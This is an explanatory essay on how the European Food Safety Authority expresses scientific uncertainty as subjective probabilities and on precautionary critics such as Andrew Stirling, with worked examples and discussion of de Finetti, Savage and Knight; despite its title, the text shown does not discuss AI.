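# Subjective Probability in Regulatory Science and Its Precautionary Critics, from Food Safety to AI

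## What the dispute over probability and precaution is about

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the European Union on food safety and on animal and plant health, while others, mainly officials in the European Commission and the member states, make the rules. Since 2018 EFSA has asked its experts to say how sure they are of their conclusions, as a probability wherever they can. Some scholars of precaution, the practice of guarding against a harm before anyone has proved it, think this is a mistake for many of the questions that reach such an agency. They argue that experts have no probability to give on those questions, and that giving one anyway misleads the people who have to decide.

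BEH-TEBP is a brominated flame retardant found in trace amounts in food. When EFSA's panel on contaminants assessed whether Europeans' current intake was a health concern, it had too few food measurements to estimate intake across the continent, so it used published figures from the United Kingdom and Norway. From these it calculated a margin of exposure, which is a reference dose from toxicity studies divided by the dose people actually get. The margin was about a million, and the panel had already judged, with 90 to 99% certainty, that 1,500 would be enough. *Update of the risk assessment on emerging and novel brominated flame retardants* concluded with "95–99% certainty (i.e. probability)" that, leaving tumours aside, current exposure raises no health concern.

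Andrew Stirling, who studies science and technology policy at the University of Sussex, argues in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* that some states of knowledge give "no firm basis for probabilities". He was writing six years before EFSA published its guidance, and not about flame retardants, and a margin of a million might not trouble him. Still, his argument is about this kind of evidence, in which two countries stand in for a whole continent. The 95% is the panel's own judgement, not the result of a survey or experiment, and the two sides disagree about whether such a judgement should be expressed as a number.

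### Who judges and who decides

EFSA's reasons for wanting the number begin with a division of labour. Assessors judge the science and describe the uncertainty, and decision-makers work out what to do about it. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) set out these roles in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, the long technical companion to the guidance. They define uncertainty very broadly, as any limitation in what the assessors know at the time, whether it comes from a small sample, a doubtful model or a study that nobody has done.

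In *Update of the risk assessment of polybrominated diphenyl ethers (PBDEs) in food*, which covers an older family of flame retardants, the contaminants panel judged with more than 70% certainty that average intake among toddlers raises a concern for development and reproduction in half of the dietary surveys it considered. The panel's job ends there, because toxicologists have no special authority on whether 70% certainty justifies a limit on some food or a warning to parents. That depends on what the limit would cost and how much a government will pay to protect toddlers from a harm that may not be real.

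Benford and colleagues argue that this division favours numbers over cautious words. A panel that calls a risk "negligible" has in effect told the official that it doesn't warrant action, which is a value judgement and not the panel's to make, whereas a panel that gives a probability of less than 1% leaves the official to decide whether that matters. Words also mean different things to different readers, as EFSA points out in *Uncertainty in scientific assessments*, its page for the general public. EFSA adds that if experts are 90 to 99% certain of a conclusion, decision-makers can be expected to have high confidence in measures that follow from it. If the experts are only 33 to 66% certain, decision-makers may lean towards precautionary measures, unless more research could soon reduce the uncertainty.

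In EFSA's view, officials use a probability to decide how careful to be. The critics worry that an official who reads "95% certain" will conclude that no further caution is needed.

### Two meanings of probability

Much of the dispute is about what a probability is, and the word has two standard meanings. In the frequency sense, a probability is the share of times something happens over a long run of similar cases. If inspectors test 10,000 boxes of eggs and find Salmonella in 30, the probability for a box of that kind is about 0.3%, and anyone who doubts the figure can test more boxes. In the other sense, a probability is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects something to be true, given their evidence. This is called a subjective probability. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.9 expects it to be true as strongly as they would expect to draw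 a white ball from a well-shaken urn of 90 white balls and 10 black ones.

The panel's 95 to 99% probability that current intake of BEH-TEBP is harmless can only be a degree of belief. The intake either does harm or does not, and there is no series of repeated cases from which to calculate a frequency. Quite often, though, the same sentence refers to both a frequency and a degree of belief. In *Risk assessment of N‐nitrosamines in food*, which covers a group of compounds that includes several carcinogens, the contaminants panel asked how probable it was that the margin of exposure at the 95th percentile of intake would fall below 10,000 if it could resolve every uncertainty it had identified. The 95th percentile is a frequency, the level that 95% of daily exposures do not exceed, and the probability is a degree of belief about where that level lies. Benford and colleagues tell assessors to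 keep the two separate. The distinction matters in practice because more research can reduce the experts' uncertainty but not the variation in what people eat.

Benford and colleagues also accept that uncertainty in this sense depends on who is judging and when. Two careful panels could look at the same studies of BEH-TEBP and give different probabilities without either having made a mistake. Those probabilities can still be checked. A panel is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so that about nine in ten of the conclusions it holds at 90% turn out to be true. But this check requires many conclusions whose truth later becomes known, and the truth about the slow effects of a trace chemical may never be known.

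A degree of belief also has to change in a particular way when new evidence arrives. The rule is Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

Here P(H | E) means the probability of a hypothesis H given a piece of evidence E. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panel starts out 20% sure that a chemical harms the liver at the amounts people eat. A laboratory then runs a test that comes out positive for 80% of harmful chemicals and 10% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such chemicals, 160 of the 200 harmful ones and 80 of the 800 harmless ones would test positive. Since 160 of those 240 chemicals are harmful, a positive result should raise the panel's probability from 20% to about 67%. A negative result should lower it to about 5%, since 40 of the 760 chemicals that test negative are harmful.

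A more sceptical panel that started at 1% should be at about 7% after the same positive result, while the first panel is at 67%. A second positive test, independent of the first and just as reliable, takes the sceptics to 39% and the others to 94%. A third such test takes them to 84% and 99%. The starting point makes a large difference after one test but hardly matters once there is enough evidence. This convergence depends on the tests going wrong independently of one another. If all three had used the same mislabelled batch, the second and third would add almost nothing, which is why Benford and colleagues ask assessors to look for dependencies between their sources of uncertainty.

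Stirling's objection applies to this arithmetic. He writes that the ease of Bayesian methods leads people to assert that "it is always possible to obtain a probability". Bayes' theorem only shows how to get from one probability to another, so somebody has to supply the 20%, the 80% and the 10%. The assertion is true in the sense that anybody can write down a number, but when a chemical or technology is new, there may be very little evidence to base that number on.

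### Precaution, and Stirling's matrix

The precautionary principle allows authorities to take protective measures before scientists have established a suspected harm. EU food law includes a version of it. Some versions require such measures. *The Idea of Precaution*, an ethical study of rules for new biotechnologies, examines the thesis that authorities have this duty even when the probability of damage is known only to be above zero.

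The precautionary principle neither requires nor forbids numerical probabilities. EFSA and its critics can therefore agree that officials may act without proof and still disagree about what experts should give them first. Stirling wants precaution to start a wider discussion that includes more people and more alternatives. His reason, according to *Framing 'fracking'*, a study of British attitudes to shale gas, is that in new, complex or fast-changing circumstances nobody can confidently reduce the uncertainties to "single definite probabilities". EFSA's panels could answer that they seldom do this, and mostly give an approximate probability, meaning a range or a limit, such as "95 to 99%" or "more than 70%". That meets only part of the objection, because somebody still has to choose the ends of the range.

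To show where he thinks probabilities do and do not belong, Stirling sorts states of knowledge by how much people know about what could happen and how much they know about how likely each outcome is. Together, these two dimensions form a matrix with four cells. *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing*, which applies the scheme to paying for disasters, describes both dimensions as matters of degree.

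| | People know the possible outcomes and agree on them | The outcomes are in dispute or partly unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **There is an accepted basis for likelihoods** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **There is no accepted basis for likelihoods** | Uncertainty (Knightian) | Ignorance |

Stirling uses "uncertainty" far more narrowly than EFSA does. His meaning goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty, as *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* recounts. Without a label such as "Knightian uncertainty", the two sides can easily misunderstand each other. Stirling complains that people stretch the word "uncertainty" to cover situations in which ordinary probabilities work well enough.

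The eggs are a case of risk. Inspectors know what can go wrong, and after 10,000 boxes they know roughly how often it does.

EFSA's own assessment of polychlorinated naphthalenes (PCNs), *Risks for animal and human health*, contains an example of Knightian uncertainty. PCNs are industrial chemicals that also get into food, and assessors want to know whether they damage DNA. The possible answers are clear, but the contaminants panel had so little information that it could neither reach a conclusion nor make "any useful quantification of its uncertainty". The same panel was at least 99% certain that the amounts of hexaCNs, one group of PCNs, in people's diet raise no health concern, but that figure covers only effects other than DNA damage.

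Ambiguity is about which outcomes matter. For example, a crop that tolerates a weedkiller lets farmers clear their fields of weeds more thoroughly. Farmers and ecologists may agree entirely on how many weeds will be left, but farmers see a better harvest while ecologists see fewer seeds for birds in winter. A more accurate forecast of the weeds would not settle whether the crop is harmful, because they mean different things by harm.

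Ignorance means not knowing everything that could happen. For years farmers fed cattle the rendered remains of other animals. British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or mad cow disease, in 1986, and ten years later scientists linked it to a fatal brain disease in people. An assessor judging the safety of cattle feed in the 1970s could have put careful probabilities on every known hazard and would still have missed this one.

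A question can move from one cell to another. Stirling stresses that learning more can undo what people thought they knew, as when a new study shows that a risk that seemed well understood was not.

EFSA accepts more of this scheme than its use of percentages suggests. Benford and colleagues hold that assessors can use subjective probability for any well-defined question, meaning one that an observation or study, possible at least in principle, would settle without dispute. In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, they call a question that assessors cannot make well-defined "literally unquantifiable". Requiring well-defined questions deals with a good deal of ambiguity, but it leaves open who chooses the definition. Benford and colleagues exclude unknown unknowns, which Stirling calls ignorance, from the probability.

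The main disagreement between the two sides is about Knightian uncertainty, and even that is smaller than it first looks. Benford and colleagues grant that an assessor with a well-defined question may be unable to judge how large some source of uncertainty is. They call such cases "deep" uncertainty, citing Stirling. Any probability the panel gives is then conditional on assumptions about the part it could not quantify, and the panel has to say so. But they attribute the inability to "that assessor", with the evidence available at the time, so a colleague who knows more might be able to quantify the uncertainty. Stirling attributes it to the state of knowledge, so a number would have no firm basis whoever produced it.

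### The guidance from 2015 to 2026

EFSA developed its present rule slowly. In December 2006 its Scientific Committee, which sets methods for all the panels, adopted an opinion on the uncertainty in estimates of what people eat, with three tiers from description in words to full probability calculations. In 2013 the Committee decided to write guidance on uncertainty in general. It endorsed a draft on 9 June 2015 and invited comments from 18 June to 10 September. According to EFSA's *Outcome of a public consultation on the draft Guidance document*, 33 interested parties sent 288 comments, and EFSA answered them under 41 themes.

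The Committee accepted a revised draft for trial on 17 February 2016, and over one year every panel and unit applied it to at least one assessment. The trial raised doubts about putting numbers on uncertainty, many of them about the role of expert judgement. There was also a suggestion that some kinds of EFSA's work did not need uncertainty analysis, but the Committee rejected it, and the analysis is now unconditional across EFSA. The Committee still wanted uncertainty expressed in numbers, but conceded that the numbers need not cover every source. Assessors should express in numbers the combined effect of as many sources of uncertainty as they can and describe the rest in words. They must report the result in a form that suits the decision-makers and the law.

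The Committee adopted the guidance in November 2017 and EFSA published it in January 2018. EFSA began using it in general scientific areas in autumn 2018, with regulated products to follow in stages. A companion guidance on communicating uncertainty came out in January 2019.

On 7 and 8 July 2026 the Scientific Committee heard a preliminary evaluation of EFSA's general guidance documents more than five years old. The minutes of EFSA's *131st Plenary meeting* (2026) record that the uncertainty guidance remains valid, though they date it to 2019, the year of the companion. Only the guidance on the threshold of toxicological concern, a screening method, and an older opinion on the same method plainly needed rewriting. The minutes give no reasons for the verdict on uncertainty, so it is evidence that EFSA sees no need to revise the guidance, but hardly any evidence of how good the panels' probabilities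 have been. EFSA expected to complete the evaluation by autumn and to publish the final list of guidance to develop or revise in spring 2027. As of 7 October 2026 no final evaluation had appeared. The *132nd Plenary meeting* was scheduled for 23 and 24 September, but its minutes are not yet out, and the *133rd Plenary meeting* is due on 18 and 19 November.

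## How EFSA turns an uncertain conclusion into a probability

*Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) sets out the steps that take a panel from a question to a reported probability. A panel can skip most of them if it is following a standardised procedure, one that fixes every step in advance and that officials have already accepted. EFSA often uses these procedures for products that need approval before sale. They already allow for the usual uncertainties. For example, toxicologists often apply a default factor of 100 to cover differences between animals and people and between one person and another. The panel then looks only for uncertainties the procedure doesn't cover, such as those from a badly run study, and if it finds none, it reports that and stops.

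Other questions need the full analysis. Suppose that a chemical has turned up in apple juice, and the European Commission asks EFSA whether the juice is safe for toddlers. (The chemical is imaginary, as are all the figures for it below.)

### Asking a question that has an answer

The panel cannot give a probability that the juice is "safe", because two people could agree on every fact about the juice and still disagree about whether it is safe. Benford and colleagues, in the longer companion to the guidance, suggest asking whether people could bet on the answer. People can bet on the final score of a match because everyone will agree afterwards on who won the bet, but they cannot bet on whether it will be a good game, because people mean different things by "good". The test is based on a theory of rational betting, but a panel can apply it without the theory.

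A question that passes the test is well-defined. The study that would settle it only has to be possible in principle. For example, the average weight of everyone in the EU at a given moment is a well-defined quantity, even though nobody could weigh them all at once. Other quantities are harder to define because no study could observe them directly. The margin of exposure is a calculated ratio, and whether a substance is "genotoxic" (damages genetic material) depends partly on which tests count. In such cases the panel can rely on legislation or official guidance that specifies which data to use and how to interpret them.

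Benford and colleagues advise checking the question one word at a time and replacing any word that is vague, like "high", or that contains a decision about acceptable risk, like "safe". The juice panel might ask whether, for EU toddlers at the 95th percentile of juice consumption, the chemical raises the yearly rate of kidney stones by less than 1 in 1,000. A trial could answer that question in principle, though it would have to be impossibly large. The Commission should set the figure of 1 in 1,000, because it is a decision about how much harm to tolerate.

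This step also determines which doubts the probability has to reflect. If the Commission accepts a study of ten member states as a good enough basis for its decision, the panel can leave out doubt about whether the other seventeen differ. The probability it reports then covers only those ten countries, and a reader who applies it to the whole EU will be too confident.

### Listing what could be wrong

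The panel next lists its sources of uncertainty, which it should start doing while it is still planning the work. Benford and colleagues supply a checklist that covers the material used in an assessment and the method. Problems with the material include small samples, inaccurate measurements and missing studies. Problems with the method include factors that the panel left out and a calculation that may have the wrong structure. For the juice, the laboratories may have tested only a few brands, parents may misremember how much their children drink, and the only toxicity study may have been on rats. The panel's method may also assume that harm depends on average intake over months, when a single large glass could matter more.

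These doubts deserve more attention the larger they are and the more the answer depends on them. The panel may know almost nothing about a brand that hardly any toddler drinks, but learning more about it would barely change the answer.

At this stage the panel may rate its uncertainties with words such as "low" and "high". These ratings have no inherent sum, and the guidance warns against adding them up or reading a total off a grid unless there is a reasoned basis for that particular rule.

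### Judging the combined effect

The quickest way to get a probability is for the experts to consider all the listed uncertainties together and make one judgement, but this gets harder as the list grows. Alternatively, they can judge the most uncertain parts of the assessment separately, combine those judgements by calculation, and then allow for the remaining uncertainties. Benford and colleagues consider this more reliable, because people are often bad at combining probabilities in their heads.

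Either way, the experts have to supply some numbers, through a procedure called expert elicitation. They need basic training in judging probabilities, and they review the evidence together before giving their judgements. The report names them and gives their reasons but does not reveal who said what. For a judgement that could change the conclusion, EFSA recommends a formal procedure led by someone trained in it, which takes a lot of time. For less important judgements, a discussion at an ordinary meeting is enough.

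If a calculation gives 75% and experts then have to adjust it for everything the calculation left out, they will tend to stay too close to 75%, a bias known as anchoring. The suggested remedy is for them to make a first adjustment, discuss what might call for a larger one, and then revise their figure.

To help experts who cannot name an exact figure, EFSA recommends a standard scale:

| Probability | Label |
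|---|---|
| 99–100% | Almost certain |
| 95–99% | Extremely likely |
| 90–95% | Very likely |
| 66–90% | Likely |
| 33–66% | About as likely as not |
| 10–33% | Unlikely |
| 5–10% | Very unlikely |
| 1–5% | Extremely unlikely |
| 0–1% | Almost impossible |
| Over 50% | *Wider option:* more likely than not |
| 0–100% | *Wider option:* inconclusive, cannot conclude or unknown |

Experts should choose a band by its numerical range, since the words are only labels. A panel that uses a label has to print the range next to it, as in "Likely (66–90% probability)". Experts can also choose several bands, set their own range or give a precise figure. An expert who is very unsure can start with the full 0–100% range and rule out the bands that the evidence makes implausible. If the evidence rules out none of them, the expert has no basis for giving a probability.

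The scale is only for expressing uncertainty, not variation between people. A panel may use it to say how probable it is that more than 5% of toddlers exceed the safe dose, but not to describe the proportion of toddlers who do.

EFSA adapted the scale from one used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means any probability above 66%. EFSA capped it at 90% because experts who chose "likely" were sometimes sure that a higher band would be too high. The IPCC's authors advise using their scale only where the evidence is robust or the experts largely agree. EFSA allows its scale for any well-defined question, so a percentage in an EFSA opinion does not by itself show that the evidence was good.

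Benford and colleagues let experts give a probability as a range, such as "66 to 90%", meaning that the experts judge that their probability would fall inside it if they took more time to work it out. On the strict Bayesian view, a person's probability for something is one precise number, so a range is not a probability. Benford and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that other theorists, such as Peter Walley, accept imprecise probabilities, but their own reasons for allowing ranges are mostly practical. Experts find ranges easier to give and can widen them when the evidence is weaker, while a single figure can make a rough judgement look more exact than it is. A range is also often all that the official needs. If the Commission would do the same thing at 1% as at 4%, "less than 5%" is enough.

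Ranges also help with the worry that experts who are unsure of their probability need a second probability for the first, a third for the second, and so on. EFSA tells them to include that doubt in the original judgement. If 66 to 90% feels too confident, they should widen the range until it no longer does.

### Why EFSA wants a number

All this takes more work than writing that the risk is probably low, but experts, like their readers, interpret such words differently. Two members of the juice panel could both sign a report that describes the uncertainty as "low" when one means a 2% chance that the conclusion is wrong and the other means 20%. If they had to give figures, they would discover the disagreement in time to discuss it.

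Officials also have to compare quantities. If exposure is estimated at 10 and the safe dose at 20, in the same units, they need to know how probable it is that exposure is really above the safe dose. A statement that both estimates are uncertain does not help them much.

Another reason is that officials who get only words will supply a number themselves, perhaps without noticing. Suppose a limit on the juice chemical would cost €10 million and would prevent €100 million of harm if the chemical turns out to be harmful. An official who weighs only these sums and rejects the limit is acting as if the probability of harm were below 10%. Benford and colleagues argue that if somebody is going to make that judgement, it should be the people who know the evidence. Their argument seems right for an official who weighs costs against benefits. It is weaker for one who imposes the limit because the law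 requires protection until the juice is shown to be harmless, since that decision doesn't imply any particular probability.

During the consultation and trial, some people objected that subjective numbers are unscientific. EFSA replied that experts rely on judgement anyway, for example when they choose a statistical model or decide that a study of rats is relevant to children. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks words are more objective, but it does not show whether the panels are well calibrated.

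Others would rather deal with uncertainty by making conservative assumptions, such as that all juice is as contaminated as the worst sample. Benford and colleagues answer that this also involves probability, because calling an assumption conservative means judging that the truth is probably no worse and that this probability is high enough. They want experts to make the first judgement openly and leave the second to officials.

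### Combining the parts by calculation

The juice panel's reasoning has three premises, and it has judged a minimum probability for each:

- A toddler at the 95th percentile drinks no more than 0.5 kg of juice a day (at least 95%).
- The juice contains on average no more than 0.02 mg of the chemical per kg (at least 90%).
- An intake of up to 0.01 mg a day raises the yearly rate of kidney stones by less than 1 in 1,000 (at least 90%).

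Since 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, the conclusion is true if all three premises are true. It is tempting to say that the conclusion must be about 90% probable, like the weakest premises. To see why this is too high, imagine 1,000 equally probable ways that the world could be, given what the panel knows. The premise about consumption is false in at most 50 of them, the one about concentration in at most 100, and the one about kidney stones in at most 100. In the worst case these never overlap, and then at least one premise is false in 250 of the 1,000. That leaves 750 in which all of them are true. So the probability of the conclusion is at least

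1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.75, or 75%.

This calculation holds however the premises are related. If the panel has good reason to think they are independent, meaning that learning about one would not change its view of the others, it can multiply the probabilities instead. This gives 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.7695, so the conclusion is at least about 77% probable.

Assuming independence adds only two percentage points, which is hardly worth it when independence can fail in unexpected ways. Suppose the same instrument measured the chemical in the juice and in the rats' feed. If it reads too low, the juice contains more of the chemical than the panel thinks. If it reads too high, the rats stayed healthy on a smaller dose than the panel thinks, so the chemical is more toxic. Either error threatens a premise, but they can't both happen, and mutually exclusive errors push the probability of the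 conclusion down towards 75%. Errors that tend to occur together raise it, to as much as 90% if the premises are exactly 95%, 90% and 90% probable.

Benford and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to quantities and call it probability bounds analysis. In their example, there is less than a 10% probability that a food contains more than 10 mg of a substance per kg, and less than a 5% probability that someone eats more than 0.2 kg of the food a day. Intake can exceed 10 × 0.2 = 2 mg a day only if at least one of those values is exceeded, so the probability that it does is less than 10% + 5% = 15%.

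The guaranteed minimum becomes less informative as the number of premises grows. With ten premises, each at least 90% probable, the guaranteed minimum for the conclusion is 0%, while independence would give about 35%. The panel could then try to work out how the premises depend on one another, which usually takes a specialist. Or it could choose different cut-off figures, such as a higher concentration that it is more confident the juice stays below. This is legitimate as long as each figure is a real judgement and the judgements are consistent with each other.

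The panel still has to allow for the uncertainties on its list that the calculation left out, such as the possibility that a single large glass matters more than the average. If it judges that there is at most a 5% probability that any of them would overturn the conclusion, the same subtraction lowers the minimum probability from 75% to 70%.

### When the panel cannot give a number

EFSA claims that experts can in principle give a probability for any well-defined question, but accepts that a particular panel may be unable to judge even roughly how much some doubt matters. If there is no evidence at all, Benford and colleagues hold that nobody can give a probability and that no scientific conclusion is possible.

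EFSA requires experts to have evidence and reasons for every judgement. The guidance asks for "at least some relevant evidence" but does not specify how much. This requirement does not come from the betting test, since people bet on horses they know nothing about.

When a panel's probability leaves out some doubt, the panel has to state the assumption it is making. Suppose the juice chemical breaks down in storage into a second substance that nobody has tested. The panel might report that its conclusion is at least 70% probable *if the second substance is harmless at the amounts found in juice*. If it left out that condition, it would be making the same assumption without telling anyone.

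According to EFSA's short tutorial *Reporting uncertainty analysis*, the panel should add an explanation of which part of the assessment the doubt affects, where it comes from, why it is hard to quantify, what the panel assumed, and what might reduce it. The panel should also explain how the doubt affects the result, but not how much. For the juice, the panel could write that an untested breakdown product may add to the effect on the kidneys, and that a toxicity study would help reduce the doubt.

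The panel must not write that the added effect is "probably minor". If the experts have grounds for "minor", they can say something about the size of the doubt, and should go back and include it in the probability, even if only approximately. If they have no grounds, the word misleads the official. The same goes for "negligible", "large", "likely" and "unlikely", so a panel may not exaggerate an unquantified danger either.

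Benford and colleagues illustrate this kind of reporting with a statement on melamine that EFSA issued in 2008, almost ten years before the guidance. Melamine, an industrial chemical, had got into infant milk in China and made children severely ill. The EU did not allow imports of Chinese milk, but biscuits and chocolate made with Chinese milk powder might have reached European shops. The Commission asked for urgent advice, and EFSA published it five days later.

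There were no measurements for milk powder, so EFSA used the highest reading from Chinese infant formula, 2,563 mg per kg, as its worst case. It assumed that chocolate was one quarter milk powder and that a 20 kg child ate 42 grams of it a day. That child would take in about 1.35 mg of melamine per kg of body weight a day. The tolerable daily intake, the amount people can take in every day over a lifetime without appreciable risk, was 0.5 mg per kg. EFSA concluded that children who ate a lot of such chocolate would exceed the tolerable intake, and that those who also ate contaminated biscuits might exceed it more than threefold. But it said nobody knew whether exposure this high was occurring in Europe.

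That last sentence makes the conclusion conditional. If such chocolate is on sale, some children are getting too much melamine, but EFSA gave no probability that it is on sale. EFSA could easily have added that this was unlikely. The Commission had noted in its request that there was no evidence so far of contaminated products entering the EU, and the worst reading was far from typical. Among manufacturers whose formula tested positive, the median of each manufacturer's highest reading was 29 mg per kg, and at that level the same child would get about 3% of the tolerable intake.

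One could argue that this was some relevant evidence, and that under the later guidance EFSA should have tried to give at least an approximate probability. But the readings were of formula in China, and five days was little time to find out what was in European biscuits. A conditional conclusion was still useful, because it showed officials which products to test.

Benford and colleagues suggest that if a conditional conclusion depends entirely on an assumption the panel can say nothing about, it may be better to report that the assessment is inconclusive. The official then has to choose between ignoring the gap, paying for research and taking precautions. Each choice implies a judgement about how serious the gap is, which is why EFSA wants the experts to quantify whatever they can.

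### Reporting the result, and common errors

The summary of an opinion should give the probability and briefly describe what it leaves out. When the law requires a plain yes or no, the panel and the officials need to agree beforehand on what counts as practical certainty, the level of probability that is close enough to 0% or 100% for the decision. If they had settled on 95% for the juice, the panel, with a minimum of 70%, would have to report that it could not conclude. It would use the same phrase if it had no probability to give at all, so an official who sees "cannot conclude" should check the body of the opinion to find out which applies.

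In *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) list eight forms that a result can take, from an unqualified conclusion to a full probability distribution. They found only limited evidence on how best to explain any of them to the public. They also report that EFSA publishes a news story or other supporting material for only about a tenth of its more than 500 assessments and reports a year, so in most cases readers have only the wording of the opinion.

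The most natural mistake is to call something "unlikely" after admitting that one cannot quantify it. Writers usually do this to avoid alarming anybody. But an official will read the word as a low probability, and on EFSA's own scale it means 10 to 33%, a range that nobody on the panel has agreed to.

Another error is to treat "inconclusive" as 50%. A panel needs evidence to call something "about as likely as not (33–66%)", because that range excludes very low and very high probabilities, whereas a range of 0 to 100% excludes nothing.

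People also misread limits. "At least 70%" is compatible with 99%, so shortening it to "70%" or translating it into "likely (66–90%)" would add an upper limit that the panel never set. People can make a similar mistake with statistical results. A 95% confidence interval reflects the variation in one set of data under one statistical model, so the panel still has to allow for the possibility that the data or the model were a poor choice.

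Finally, conditions tend to get lost when people copy a conclusion. The contaminants panel was 95 to 99% certain that, leaving tumours aside, BEH-TEBP in food raises no health concern. A minister's briefing that repeated the percentage without that condition would overstate the panel's conclusion.

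## Deciding whether thin evidence can support a number

EFSA's claim that experts can in principle give a probability for any well-defined question comes from a theory of rational betting. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed one version in the 1930s, and the American statistician Leonard Savage developed another in the 1950s. Their arguments hold up well, but they are about whether a person's beliefs are consistent with one another. An official who reads "95% certain" in an opinion on a little-studied chemical worries instead about whether the experts know enough to be that sure.

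### Bets that lose whatever happens

De Finetti treated a probability as a price. An expert's probability that a chemical is harmless is the price they consider fair for a ticket that pays €1 if the chemical is harmless and nothing if it is harmful. Fair means that they would be willing either to buy or to sell the ticket at that price.

Suppose an expert considers €0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays €1 if the chemical is not harmful, and also for a ticket that pays €1 if it is. An opponent can sell the expert both tickets for €1.20. Exactly one will pay out, so the expert loses €0.20 whether or not the chemical is harmful. If the prices were €0.40 each, the opponent could buy both tickets from the expert for €0.80 and collect €1, and the expert would again lose €0.20. The expert avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to €1.

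Similar bets enforce the other rules of probability. Suppose the expert's fair prices are €0.10 for "it damages the liver but not the kidneys", €0.10 for "it damages the kidneys but not the liver" and €0.30 for "it damages exactly one of them". The opponent buys the first two tickets from the expert for €0.20 and sells the expert the third for €0.30. Whatever the expert collects on the third ticket, they owe the opponent on one of the first two, so they lose €0.10 whatever happens. To avoid this, the price of "exactly one" has to be €0.20, the sum of the other two. Conversely, nobody can build a set of bets that guarantees a loss for someone whose prices obey the rules of probability. De Finetti called such prices coherent.

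This proves that beliefs which guide bets should be coherent, but coherent beliefs can still be poorly founded. An expert who has read nothing about the chemical and sets the prices at €0.99 and €0.01 is as safe from the opponent as one who has studied it for ten years. The argument also assumes that the expert will buy and sell at a single price, but an expert who declines to trade loses nothing.

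### Savage's theorem and small worlds

Savage started from preferences instead of prices. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has spent decades studying expert judgement, illustrates the idea in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change* (Cooke, 2014). A football fan chooses either France or the United States and receives $10,000 if that team wins the next World Cup and $100 if it doesn't. A fan who picks France evidently thinks France is more likely to win.

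Savage's conditions are mostly demands for consistency. A fan who ranks France above Belgium and Belgium above the United States must rank France above the United States. Changing the size of the prizes must not change the ranking. If the fan prefers a bet on France to one on the United States, they must also prefer a bet on "France or Belgium" to one on "the United States or Belgium", since Belgium is added to both bets. Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy all his conditions, exactly one set of probabilities fits them.

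Suppose a raffle has 100 tickets and the fan thinks each is equally likely to win. If they would rather bet on France than hold 12 of the tickets, but would rather hold 13 tickets than bet on France, their probability for France is between 12% and 13%. A raffle with more tickets can narrow this range as far as one likes.

But Savage also assumed that, given any two bets, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A toxicologist with one poor study may have no view on whether to bet on the chemical or on 40 raffle tickets, and also none on whether to bet on it or on 20, so the theorem produces no number for her.

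Cooke mentions another restriction, on events that people can bring about themselves. If offered $10 for cleaning his cellar next week, he would rather have the $10 depend on a coin toss, but for $1 million he would clean the cellar. His preference changes with the prize, so it reveals no probability that the cellar will get cleaned. For the same reason, an official's choices cannot reveal a probability that her own ministry will enforce a limit.

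Savage restricted the theory to what he called small worlds, in which a person can lay out the relevant possibilities and the results of each action in advance. He thought it ridiculous to plan one's whole life this way, and doubted that anyone could fully plan even a picnic or a game of chess. He had no rule for telling when a world is small enough, which he thought was probably a matter of judgement and experience. EFSA's requirement that a question be well defined helps to make a world small, but it does not guarantee that the panel has thought of everything that bears on the answer.

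### What Knight allowed

Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty as part of an explanation of profit. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921), he borrows the example of a champagne maker who always loses some bottles to bursting. Since the proportion hardly changes, the maker treats the loss as a cost and adds it to the price. Insurance likewise turns fire losses into a regular cost by pooling many buildings. Knight argued that if all business hazards were like this, competition would leave no profit.

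Knight separated three kinds of probability. Anyone can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die without throwing it. To find the chance of a fire, an insurer has to count how many similar buildings burned in the past. Knight called the third kind estimates, and his example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. That decision is "so entirely unique" that there aren't enough similar ones to count.

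In Knight's account, the manufacturer judges how far to trust his own opinion, and this judgement has the form of a fraction, like any probability. But Knight called it "fatally misleading" to treat that fraction as an objective chance.

Benford and colleagues, writing for EFSA, answer the objection that Knightian uncertainty is unquantifiable by definition. They reply that their guidance uses subjective probability, "which Knight recognised as an option". They take the point from Cooke, who found a sentence where Knight says one could also use the terms "objective" and "subjective" probability for risk and uncertainty respectively.

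The sentence appears at the start of Knight's eighth chapter, and what follows it supports EFSA's case. Knight goes on to say that when someone faces a single decision, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to their conduct. Elsewhere he describes a man who knows that an urn holds red and black balls but not how many of each. Knight says that if the man has to bet, he must act as if the chances were equal. So anyone who cites Knight to show that experts cannot put a number on a unique case has misread him.

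Cooke goes further, writing that in Knight's work deep uncertainty "simply meant subjective probability". But he also says that in 1921 Knight did not know how to measure a subjective probability, so the sentence can hardly be an endorsement of EFSA's kind of number. Knight also insisted that the businessman makes two separate judgements, estimating both how the venture will turn out and how good that estimate is. The economist Irving Fisher held that there was only one judgement. Knight explicitly disagreed, though he granted that after deciding, people tend to combine the two into a single degree of confidence. EFSA asks its experts to combine them when it tells them to include doubts about a probability in the probability itself.

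The reply therefore deals with "unquantifiable by definition" but not with Stirling's complaint that such numbers have no firm basis. Knight had the same complaint, since he thought a fraction could not be checked without a class of similar cases behind it. But he softened it by writing that there are all gradations between a well-insured hazard and a unique judgement, and that there is probably always some basis for comparison. He also noticed that even if nobody can group similar events, one can group the same person's judgements and see how often they turn out right.

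### Keynes, Aven and the evidence behind the number

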